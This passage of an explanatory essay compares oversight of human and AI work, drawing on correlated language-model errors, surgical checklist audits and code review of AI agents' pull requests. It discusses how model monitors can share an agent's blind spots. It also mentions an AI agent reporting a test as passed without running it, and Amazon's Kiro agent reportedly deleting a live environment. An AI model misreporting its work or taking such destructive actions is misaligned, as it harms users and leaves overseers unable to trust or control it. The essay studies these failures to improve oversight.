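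Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had tested only one small problem and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They said extra versions could still be useful, but less so than the independence formula predicts. Proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that software on which lives depend must fail so rarely that no feasible experiment could establish that versions fail independently.

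The idea has become attractive again because language models make extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Extra checks are cheap too, since a company can easily ask three models instead of one to review a script. How much the extra reviews help depends on how similar the models' errors are.

Different language models seem to make quite similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models that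 did not resemble each other would probably agree more often than chance. But a company choosing checkers has the same problem whether the models resemble each other or the question misleads them all.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, so a second model from another company may not provide an independent check. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to mark the others' answers. The marking models generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. This can happen even if they don't favour their own work.

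*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures something closer to r. It compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the result almost unchanged.

The 0.77 correlation doesn't apply directly to checkers, because a forecast can be wrong by degrees, whereas a checker either catches an error or misses it. If misses did correlate that strongly, about 16 per cent of errors would get past two models that each miss 20 per cent. For two people with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, the figure would be 6 to 9 per cent. The models studied are older than the ones companies use now. The finding about accuracy gives some reason to doubt that newer ones are more diverse, but only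 new measurements would show whether they are. A retailer deciding whom to pair would also want to know the correlation between a person's misses and a model's, which neither study measures.

### When separate checkers disagree

One drawback of making checkers more different is that they will contradict each other more often. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision warning system that works out which of two aircraft should climb and which should descend.

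BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives the sequence to the second. At 21:34:49 the controller, who had noticed the danger late, began telling the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS issued a command to climb in the Tupolev and a command to descend in the Boeing. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew told him they were descending only 13 seconds before the collision. Both aircraft were still descending when they collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

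The arrangement was good by the formula's standards, because the controller worked from ground radar and TCAS from signals between the aircraft. TCAS did catch the controller's error, with 36 seconds to spare. But the formula assumes that one catch is enough, and here it wasn't, because the crew had two orders and no clear rule about which took priority. The BFU found the regulations on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, and concluded that crews must always follow a TCAS order at once and then tell the controller. It also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested.

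Some systems can avoid the problem by having a safe response to any disagreement. Knight and Leveson mention Swedish railways that ran two separately written signalling programs and turned the signals red whenever the results differed. Two aircraft on a collision course have no equivalent of a red signal, but the retailer can hold a database script if either of two checkers objects, until somebody has looked into the objection. This usually causes only a delay. Holding an urgent repair to a failing system may do harm too, so someone has to decide in advance which checker prevails in such cases.

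### One checker, one blind spot

A single shared checker, if it is consistent, can't contradict itself in this way, and everyone knows whose verdict counts. It also needn't miss more on average than separate checkers do. If people and the agent together propose 100 harmful changes and every checker misses 20 per cent, 20 get through whether the two sides share a checker or have their own.

The difference is which 20 they are and whether anyone finds out. Suppose the retailer has one checker for engineers and another for agents, and only the engineers' checker makes the mistake about shared addresses. An engineer's script passes on Monday, an agent's identical script fails on Tuesday, and somebody is likely to ask why. If the engineers' checker reviews both, both scripts pass, and nothing in the company's records would prompt anyone to look.

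One answer is to have two unlike checkers, perhaps a person and a model, examine every change from human operators and AI systems, with either checker able to block it. The scheme remains symmetric because every action still faces the same checkers and the same standard. If the correlation between the checkers' misses is between 0 and 0.5, the scheme would let through 4 to 12 of the 100 harmful changes instead of 20. It would also take about twice the checking, and if each checker wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless changes, the two together could flag nearly 2 per cent. The extra work and false alarms are probably not justified for most changes, but they seem well justified for the few that could destroy the customer database.

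A checker can be more independent of one actor than of the other. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share the agent's misconceptions but easily spot an engineer's mistakes, while a human reviewer who trained alongside the engineers may share their misconceptions and more easily spot the agent's mistakes. In an invented example, a monitor catches 90 of every 100 harmful changes by engineers but only 70 of every 100 by the agent. If both made the same number of harmful changes, the monitor's records would make the agent look safer because the monitor missed more of the agent's changes. Planting known faults in the work of both would reveal the difference in detection rates.

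## Whether the check is really carried out: evidence from surgical checklists

An independent check works only if someone carries it out. Surgery offers good evidence of how often people skip checks, because hospitals in many countries use versions of the same short checklist, and researchers have compared what staff recorded with what they did in the operating room.

### Three pauses in an operation

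The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the original version, which has 19 items. The operating team stops three times to confirm the items aloud.

The "sign in" comes before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional confirm that the patient has verified their own identity, the operation, the part of the body and their consent. They also confirm that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working. They go over allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.

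The "time out" comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room introduces themselves by name and role, and the team confirms the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss, the anaesthesia staff raise any concerns about this patient, and the nurses confirm that the equipment is sterile and available. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right patient's scans are on display.

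At the "sign out", before the patient leaves, a nurse states aloud the name of the operation, whether all needles, sponges and instruments are accounted for, how the specimens are labelled, and any equipment problems. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthesia professional then discuss the patient's recovery.

The items concern the patient and the operation, so they are the same for staff of every rank. A chief surgeon who is about to operate on the wrong knee fails the same item as a trainee would, and the time out gives even the most junior nurse a chance to say so. In this respect the checklist resembles symmetric oversight. But the people who confirm the items also perform the operation, and all of them are human. Trials of the checklist can therefore show whether one standard works for people of different ranks, but not what an independent checker would add or how the standard would work for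 a machine.

### Large effects and a null result

Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Canada to Tanzania, and compared patients treated before and after. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues studied a government's push to have a whole province adopt checklists in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). From July 2010, Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used one. For each of 101 hospitals, the researchers compared operations from a three-month period before it adopted its checklist with those from a three-month period after.

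A Norwegian trial published in 2015 has the strongest design of the three. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the treatment, in random order. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals started using the checklist one at a time, three to four weeks apart. Comparing the specialties that had started with those still waiting helps to separate the checklist's effect from general improvement over time.

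| Study | Operations or patients before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 and 3,083 | 1.6% to 1.0% | 19.9% to 12.4% |

The studies counted complications differently, so only the changes are comparable. Neither the two Ontario changes nor the fall in Norwegian deaths was statistically significant.

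The study by Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals could account for some of the benefit. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues argue that having study personnel in the operating room did not cause the improvement, but they accept that the Hawthorne effect is hard to separate from the effect of the checklist, which is itself designed to make colleagues aware of one another's work.

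Results from individual hospitals give some idea of how the checklist helped. The researchers tracked six basic safety steps, such as counting the sponges. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent, as one would expect if the checklist made people do something they used to skip. Another hospital already took all six steps for 94 per cent of patients and continued to do so, but its complication rate still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The conversations may have helped in a way that the six steps don't measure, or the hospital may have been improving for other reasons.

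In Norway, staff reported completing all three parts of the checklist in 73 per cent of operations after its introduction. Complications occurred in 11.5 per cent of those operations and 12.4 per cent overall, which implies a rate of about 15 per cent when staff completed only part of the checklist or none of it. That is still well below the earlier 19.9 per cent, so full completion can't explain the whole fall. Partial use may have helped. The mix of operations also changed, with orthopaedic surgery rising from 33 to 55 per cent of the total, although the checklist's effect remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this. The trial randomised only the order in which five specialties adopted the checklist, which leaves more room for accidental differences than randomising thousands of patients.

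### Why Ontario's hospitals saw so little change

Ontario's result could mean that the checklist does little in ordinary hospitals, or that the hospitals didn't really use it. A rough calculation shows how poor the use would have to be. Suppose proper use reduces deaths by a fraction R, teams use the checklist properly in a fraction f of operations, and it does nothing in the rest. Deaths across all operations then fall by

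f × R

In the study by Haynes and colleagues, R was about 47 per cent. The confidence interval for Ontario runs from a 20 per cent fall in deaths to a 3 per cent rise, so if both results are right, f could be at most 20/47, or about 43 per cent. If R is instead taken from the four high-income hospitals, where deaths fell less, from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, f could be up to 60 per cent.

Ontario's hospitals reported using a checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. If staff used it properly in those operations, the checklist must have had a much smaller effect there than at the eight hospitals. But the hospitals supplied the figure themselves, typically through a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, questions such reports. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory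 checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. If Ontario's rate were similar, an effect as large as the one Haynes and colleagues found would fit within Ontario's confidence interval. Checking the compliance rate could have shown whether the checklist had less effect in Ontario or was often not properly used, but nobody had done so.

The Dutch figures also show why it isn't enough to compare operations with and without a completed checklist. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower when staff completed it and 57 per cent higher when they didn't fill in any of it. Skipping the checklist is unlikely to have caused that many deaths. Urbach and colleagues think selection probably explains much of the difference, as it would if staff skipped the checklist when a patient was already in serious trouble.

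Other differences between the studies may also matter. Before the eight-hospital study, only two of the hospitals routinely confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site aloud in the operating room, so there was plenty to improve. About 60 per cent of Ontario's operations were on outpatients, who generally face less risk. An underlying trend is less likely to explain the Ontario result, because surgical results tend to improve over time and this would have made the checklist look better than it was. Critics writing in Longwoods, a Canadian health-care publication, objected to the Ontario study's methods and feared that the study would do patients a disservice. Some of them had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada, so they knew it well but also had a stake in its reputation.

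Combining studies hasn't settled the matter. Urbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of three before-and-after studies in which deaths fell by 43 per cent and complications by 37 per cent. Pooling studies makes estimates more precise, but it can't remove a weakness they all share. According to AHRQ PSNet, the US health-care research agency's patient safety site, a later review of 25 studies found fewer complications in resource-poor settings but no apparent benefit in developed countries. The same site attributes the Norwegian trial's exception to this pattern to a structured introduction of the checklist. *Safety of surgery*, a more recent assessment of the meta-analyses, searched three databases in May 2023 and selected only three meta-analyses. It rejected the others mostly because they covered different checklists.

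On this evidence, the checklist probably prevents complications where staff had been skipping basic steps and where the hospital introduces it carefully. Its effect on deaths in well-equipped hospitals is much less certain. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) notes that little research describes how teams complete the checklist, so for most studies we don't know how much of it they carried out.

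### Ticked boxes and spoken words

Researchers who check whether surgical checklists are carried out often find that actual compliance is much lower than recorded compliance. At the hospital studied in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021), patients' notes showed 100 per cent compliance, but observers in the operating rooms found 3.5 per cent. Patient Safety Solutions describes a smaller gap at an American hospital, where staff had reported 97.6 per cent compliance, but audio recordings showed that teams followed the checklist exactly in 73.6 per cent of cases.

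In the most detailed comparison, *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen from 2021 with the electronic records, in which a nurse on the team ticks off 28 items. The recordings came from an OR Black Box, a system that captures video and sound in the operating room along with the patient's vital signs and equipment data. The records showed 89 per cent of the items as done, but the video showed that the teams completed 47 per cent.

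| Item | Ticked in the record | Said aloud at the right pause |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign in | 87% | 100% |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Anaesthesia machine and drugs checked | 69% | 2% |
| Team members introduced | 96% | 7% |
| Patient positioned correctly | 96% | 0% |

A yes-or-no question about whether the team had paused would have missed most of this. Both the video and the records showed a sign in and a time out for every operation. But the records showed 42 sign outs and the video only 36, so at least six recorded sign outs did not happen when they should have.

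The video figure understates how much checking the teams did, because an item counted only if someone said it aloud during the right pause. Staff had checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter but hardly ever said so. They counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound. An early count is still useful, though it can't rule out a sponge left behind afterwards. Leaving these items unticked would also have been misleading.

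Somebody probably ticked some of the boxes as a block. Five of the sign-in items, including the antibiotics, the risk of blood loss and the anaesthesia machine, were all ticked in 31 operations and all left blank in the other 14. These tasks are so different that teams are unlikely to have done either all five or none of them every time. The videos show no such pattern. Teams discussed the risk that the patient would inhale stomach contents in 30 operations but the risk of blood loss in only two.

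The study covers one operating room and mostly planned daytime surgery, so the 47 per cent figure can't be generalised to other hospitals. But studies outside Copenhagen found a gap too. Hospitals in Colorado reported that the checklist was standard practice. When trained observers recorded 854 checks at ten of these hospitals, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, found poor compliance. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that staff at a children's hospital followed individual items poorly, and attributed this to the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

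Such gaps can arise without anyone lying. The Copenhagen nurse has other work to do, and may tick an item because she saw a colleague do it or because somebody always does. She would also have to leave a box empty to show that the surgeon had skipped something, which is awkward in a hierarchical team. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, from a Croatian public hospital, builds on earlier research that identified hierarchy among surgical staff as a key obstacle to using the checklist properly. So a rule that covers everyone equally can depend on a junior person's willingness to record that a senior person broke it.

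### Witnesses from outside the team

If the team's own record is unreliable, a hospital can ask someone else to watch. In *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged*, observers recorded 484 checks before children's operations, noting whether staff covered six points that a parent would know about, such as the child's weight and allergies. Staff typically covered five of the six when a parent was present and two when no parent was. Parents weren't assigned to operations at random, so the cases without them may have differed in other ways. Still, a parent has separate information and a strong reason to want the check done. Like the flight attendant in the cockpit, though, a parent can't judge the technical items, such as whether the anaesthesia machine works.

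A colleague from outside the team can observe whether the team really carries out the checklist. In *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance* (2022), Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues describe a Swiss scheme in which peers observed teams using the checklist and gave them immediate feedback. In *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (2018), Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues sent independent observers to shadow all three checklist pauses at an Austrian university hospital, then reported what the hospital could improve.

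Observation also lets a hospital see whether its remedies work. Brown and colleagues replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff and used their comments to adjust the process. Over five rounds of observation, compliance rose from 3.5 to 63 per cent. The notes could not have shown this improvement because they already recorded 100 per cent compliance at the start. But staff may comply more when they are being watched, so compliance on ordinary days may have been lower than 63 per cent.

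A permanent recorder reduces that problem because staff get used to it. The one in Copenhagen had been running for nearly a year before the study. Constant recording has drawbacks, including its effect on the people recorded, and in Copenhagen the system stayed off unless patients and staff agreed. People also have to watch the videos. Software could do some of this, but a program that checked the audio for the right phrases would raise a false alarm whenever someone checked the oximeter silently, and would pass a team that recited the items without paying attention. On average, about a quarter of those present in Copenhagen were busy with something else during the pauses.

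For some checklist items, other evidence is better than a tick or a spoken confirmation. The oximeter's readings, for example, show that it is working. But no instrument shows whether the surgeon has told the nurses what could go wrong, and for that item the check consists of having the conversation.

### Machines on the checklist

Machines appear on the WHO checklist only as equipment that people must check. The trials therefore provide no evidence about holding a surgical robot or an AI tool to the same standard as the surgeon.

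Some checklist items would carry over easily. The team already confirms that the scans on display belong to the right patient. This check could also catch an AI tool's error if it had marked a tumour on another patient's scan, provided the team also asked which scan the tool had used. Other items would need rewriting. During introductions, for example, the team might want to hear which movements a robot will make without further instructions and who can stop it. A checklist with such items would need its own trial, which should record what the team does in the room as well as what they enter on the form.

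The record can also differ from what was done when a machine does the work. An AI agent can write that a test has passed when it ran the test on the wrong data or never ran it. The program that runs a test can save the result automatically, which is an advantage over an operating team that has to remember to tick a box. But a saved result shows only that the test ran, and someone still has to look at it.

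### The retailer's two boxes

The online retailer could easily create the same problem. Suppose it turns its standard into a form with two boxes, one for the trial run on a copy of the database and one for the restored backup. The engineer ticks both and runs her script. The company knows only that she ticked the boxes. If a colleague also ticks them on her word, the company has no more evidence that the checks were done.

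The company should instead have someone other than the engineer or agent who ticked the box record whether the check took place. That person should use a restoration log and a list of deleted accounts that neither the engineer nor the agent can edit.

Some parts of the check leave no reliable trace, such as whether a reviewer read the list of deleted accounts or only opened it. The company could ask a second person to go through a few randomly chosen changes with the reviewer, without advance warning. If reviewers tick every box but skip half of the readings, and the second person can always tell, the chance that a sample of 20 changes would all look fine is about one in a million. Even if reviewers skip only one reading in ten, a sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one skipped reading. If operating rooms are any guide, skipped checks are probably much more common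 than harmful changes, so a much smaller sample is enough to find them.

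## One review process for human and AI code

Programmers and AI agents already submit their code to the same review process. Much of this review happens in public on GitHub, a website where software projects store and discuss their code, so researchers can see who proposed, commented on and accepted a change.

### How a change gets in

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request or patch, which contains the edited lines and a description of what they do. Automated tests run the edited program and report anything that no longer works. A reviewer who did not write the change reads it, may ask for corrections, and approves or rejects it. Someone with the authority to do so then merges the approved change into the program. The change has no effect on users until it is merged, so reviewers can stop a faulty change before it reaches them.

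In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) follow one change through these steps. The AI agent Devin proposed a faster way for the program cal.com to process large numbers of date ranges. According to its description, the change cut the time from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. Devin also added a test that would fail if the new code took more than two seconds. Three minutes later a maintainer suggested lowering that limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it about an hour after Devin submitted it, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

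The automated tests are actor-blind, meaning they give the same result whoever wrote the code. The reviewer usually knows who wrote it, and has to judge whatever the tests don't cover. Devin's test had a limit of one second, so it would pass even if the code took 900 milliseconds. Only a reviewer who repeated the measurement would have known whether the claimed 70 milliseconds was true, and the same is true of a human programmer's claim.

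### An outage at Amazon and two remedies

A review process protects a system only if every change has to go through it. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's own AI agent, Kiro, change a live system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which a service ran, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that, according to the newspaper's sources, the AI tools had the same permissions as staff, but their output did not get the approval that human work usually would.

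Amazon blamed "user error" and denied that AI was the cause. It said somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The newspaper's sources described a second outage involving AI tools, but Amazon said no such event had affected AWS.

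Kiro could have chosen a destructive step, as the sources said, and the role could have allowed it, as Amazon said, so the two accounts agree on more than the argument suggests. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could also have deleted the environment, but neither account provides evidence of how likely an engineer would have been to fix the problem by deleting everything.

Amazon's remedy, which doesn't depend on the answer, was to require peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The rule appears to treat engineers and AI agents alike, because it applies to the system regardless of who is changing it. However, The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access and the engineer then hands the work to an agent, the agent might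 delete the environment without anyone reviewing the command. A rule requiring a colleague to approve each destructive change would have paused the deletion for review, whether Kiro or the engineer had proposed it.

A few months later, the Financial Times reported a quite different rule, this time for Amazon's retail website, which had suffered several outages. The newspaper reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to the Fortune article *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement, and its own statement says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false.

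The two sides also disagree about what caused the retail outages. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that a document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

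Amazon's account of that incident shows a problem with the senior sign-off rule, whether or not the rule ever existed. An engineer who asks a tool for advice and then types the command herself may not think of the result as AI-assisted. The rule would also let through the same mistake from a junior engineer working without AI, and it would give anyone in a hurry a reason not to mention the tool. It could still make sense if AI-assisted changes by junior staff failed much more often than other changes, but Amazon has published no figures on this.

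Roytburg also reports, citing documents CNBC obtained, that Amazon planned to add "controlled friction" to deployments involving the most critical parts of the retail site. If that friction applies to every change to those parts, nobody has to work out how much of a change came from an AI tool.

### The Linux kernel's rules

Thousands of contributors send patches for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to public mailing lists, and a maintainer for each part of the kernel decides what to accept. The kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to disclose any tool that created a meaningful part of a patch. They should identify which parts the tool affected, explain how they tested the result and, if a few prompts produced most of the code, include the prompts. The rule covers older tools too, such as scripts that rewrite code according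 to a pattern. It exempts spelling corrections, reformatting and other mechanical changes.

The Linux kernel documentation's companion page, *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line. By adding that line, a contributor certifies a legal statement about the patch, which only a human can do. The person submitting AI-generated code must review all of it, sign it and take full responsibility, and should credit the tool in an "Assisted-by" line. Under the instructions for finding bugs, an AI assistant should try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, because many of the unverified reports maintainers receive turn out to be invalid. It must never send a report itself.

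Maintainers are then free to treat a tool-generated patch like any other, reject it outright, ask for extra tests, review it more closely or put it behind human work in the queue. Contributors should expect more scrutiny when a tool produced more of the patch.

All patches take the same route into the kernel, but maintainers don't have to hold AI-assisted patches to the same standard as others. Given equally good AI-assisted patches, one maintainer could merge theirs and another could reject theirs unread. Outright rejection is the hardest option to reconcile with a common standard, because a correct patch fails on the basis of how it was made. The guidelines justify this freedom by the shortage of reviewers' time. Tools can increase the number of patches without adding reviewers, and a maintainer who has time for only 20 of 50 patches has to choose among them.

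Provenance is an easy clue to use in making that choice, but it comes from the contributor. Someone who expects a maintainer to reject AI-assisted work can leave out the "Assisted-by" line, so the extra scrutiny falls on the people who were honest. The guidelines also require contributors to understand and be able to defend what they submit, which avoids this problem because the requirement applies to everything in a submission. A reviewer can test that understanding by asking questions. Someone who copied code without understanding it would fail, whether the code came from another program or a chatbot.

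### An AI reviewer for every patch

Sashiko, an AI system for reviewing Linux kernel patches, reads everything sent to the kernel's main mailing list and several others. Gushchin (2026) announced it in March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. He works for Google, which supplies the computing power, and the service launched with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sashiko is open source, and the Linux Foundation owns the project.

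Sashiko reviews a patch in several stages, having the model examine the change from different angles, roughly as a human reviewer would. The model also reads the surrounding code, since a line that looks fine by itself can be wrong in context. For some subsystems, Sashiko supplies extra prompts explaining ideas that are hard to grasp from the code alone.

Gushchin measured Sashiko's detection rate on 1,000 recent bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. When kernel developers fix a bug, they normally add a "Fixes" line naming the patch that introduced it, which makes it possible to check whether Sashiko would have flagged that patch. Sashiko found 53 per cent of the bugs, up from a little over 30 per cent a couple of months earlier.

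The sample leaves out every bug that people caught during review, so the human score would be zero however good the reviewers were. That score therefore doesn't show that Sashiko is the better reviewer. The test measures how much a second checker adds. Suppose human reviewers miss 20 out of every 100 bugs. If Sashiko catches 53 per cent of those and the authors act on its findings, about nine get through instead of 20.

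The test doesn't show how closely Sashiko's misses match those of human reviewers. Finding out would require running Sashiko on bugs that reviewers did catch. If it found 53 per cent of those too, its misses would be uncorrelated with theirs. If it found 90 per cent, Sashiko and the reviewers would tend to miss the same bugs.

The 53 per cent is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a review that lists ten possible problems is more likely to include the real one than a review that lists two. Gushchin had no such rate. From reading Sashiko's reviews, he judged that it was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes raised trivial points. Measuring the rate would require patches known to contain no bugs, and he asked other developers to help assemble a set.

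Even with such a set, developers would have to agree on what counts as a false alarm. Because Sashiko reads the surrounding code, it sometimes reports bugs that predate the patch. Even when correct, such a report can be as much of an obstacle to a newcomer as a false one. LWN's *Exelbierd* (2026) summarises an analysis by Brian Exelbierd, who found that most reviews contain no comments about older bugs, but those that do often contain several. One reader replied that his method would miss cases where Sashiko didn't label a bug as old. The kernel developer Paul McKenney commented that somebody still needs to fix these bugs, though perhaps not the person who submitted the patch, especially if that person is a newcomer.

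Sashiko comes close to a common checker. It reviews human and AI-assisted patches the same way, and only advises the maintainer on either. But it may be less independent of some authors than others, because models from the same company tend to make similar errors. When Sashiko runs on Gemini, it may overlook mistakes in a patch written with Gemini that it would catch in one written by a person.

In May 2026, kernel developers argued about whether a patch could carry the line "Reviewed-by: Sashiko". Normally this line names a person who has examined the patch and found it acceptable. Jani Nikula objected that Sashiko's reliance on a closed model made the quality of its reviews hard to assess. Theodore Tso, who works on the ext4 file system, agreed that people should at least know which model had done the review. In *Re: Stop false review statements*, sent on 18 May, Tso (2026) suggested "Scanned-by"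 followed by the agent's name and model version, but noted that this would not show what the scan had found. He preferred a link to the review itself.

Tso reasoned that Sashiko's reviews deserve the same treatment as human reviews. When a human reviewer raises a bad objection, the kernel's permanent record doesn't include the author's reason for ignoring it, but anyone interested can look up the discussion on the mailing list. His proposal also avoids the problem with the ticked boxes in operating rooms, because a link takes readers to the findings, whereas a "Reviewed-by" line from a program shows only that the program ran. A human reviewer's line can be just as uninformative, but the person who adds it risks their reputation.

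The day before, Tso had described how the ext4 developers decided to trust Sashiko. At first they sent its reviews only to each patch's author and the maintainer. Once they were satisfied that it raised few enough false alarms, they asked for its reviews to go to their whole mailing list. He compared Sashiko with Intel's closed-source testing bot, which developers had welcomed because its reports were useful. The kernel project is leaving the decision to each subsystem, so subsystems will handle findings from the same AI reviewer differently.

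### How much review AI-written code gets

Most research on AI-written pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset of requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Studies often use only the 33,596 requests in projects with at least 100 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 71.5 per cent of these requests.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined who left review comments on these requests. They also compared 9,616 of the AI requests with 5,574 human ones from the same projects. The table shows each category as a share of all requests in its column, calculated from the paper's counts.

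| Recorded review | AI requests, all projects | AI requests, shared projects | Human requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Human only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Human and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The first four categories don't overlap and add up to 100 per cent. (The paper's text lists mixed reviews as 40.34 per cent of the reviewed AI requests, but its counts give 31.09 per cent.) The often-quoted 61.4 per cent is the share with no recorded review at all, while the share with no recorded human review is 84.1 per cent.

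The low overall figure for AI requests seems to reflect the kind of project that agents often work on, rather than neglect of AI code in particular. In the shared projects, people took a recorded part in reviewing about 30 per cent of requests, whether an AI agent or a person had written them. In the remaining projects, they did so for only about 10 per cent of AI requests, but those projects may record just as little review of human code.

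The comments themselves differed more. In the shared projects, about a quarter of the human comments on AI requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 per cent on human requests. Excluding those instructions and other commands to automated tools, people left about 0.43 comments per AI request and 0.74 per human request. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks", so they overstate how much people discussed the code.

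Duma and colleagues count an approval without comments as no review, even though the maintainer may have read the change. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Human reviewers seem to discuss AI-generated code slightly more than human-written code once a discussion starts. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code. They may have examined it more carefully, or it may have had more problems or needed more explaining. In the sample, people started only 6,519 conversations about AI-generated code, compared with 116,874 about human-written code. The sample also leaves out changes that nobody commented on.

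Authors also adopted a smaller share of the code suggestions made by AI agents (16.6 per cent) than of those made by people (56.5 per cent). Between 85 and 87 per cent of the reviews that an agent started ended after its first comment. If authors ignore most of what an AI reviewer writes, a project could send it every change and still have little real checking. However, many of the AI suggestions may have deserved to be ignored.

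### What gets past the reviewers

The number of review comments is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked instead at whether a change needed repair after it was merged. They searched the same project for fixes within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. People checked whether the fix repaired the earlier change in a sample of cases, and a language model judged the rest. When the researchers checked the model's work, 90 per cent of the fixes it had identified were genuine.

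Over the same period, 3.68 per cent of 2,012 merged AI changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.34 per cent of 4,063 human changes. Within projects that had both, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI changes (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The changes date from the first half of 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents. The agent that wrote a change usually also fixed it, and an agent that quickly submits a separate fix for every mistake would look worse by this measure than a person who corrects several at once.

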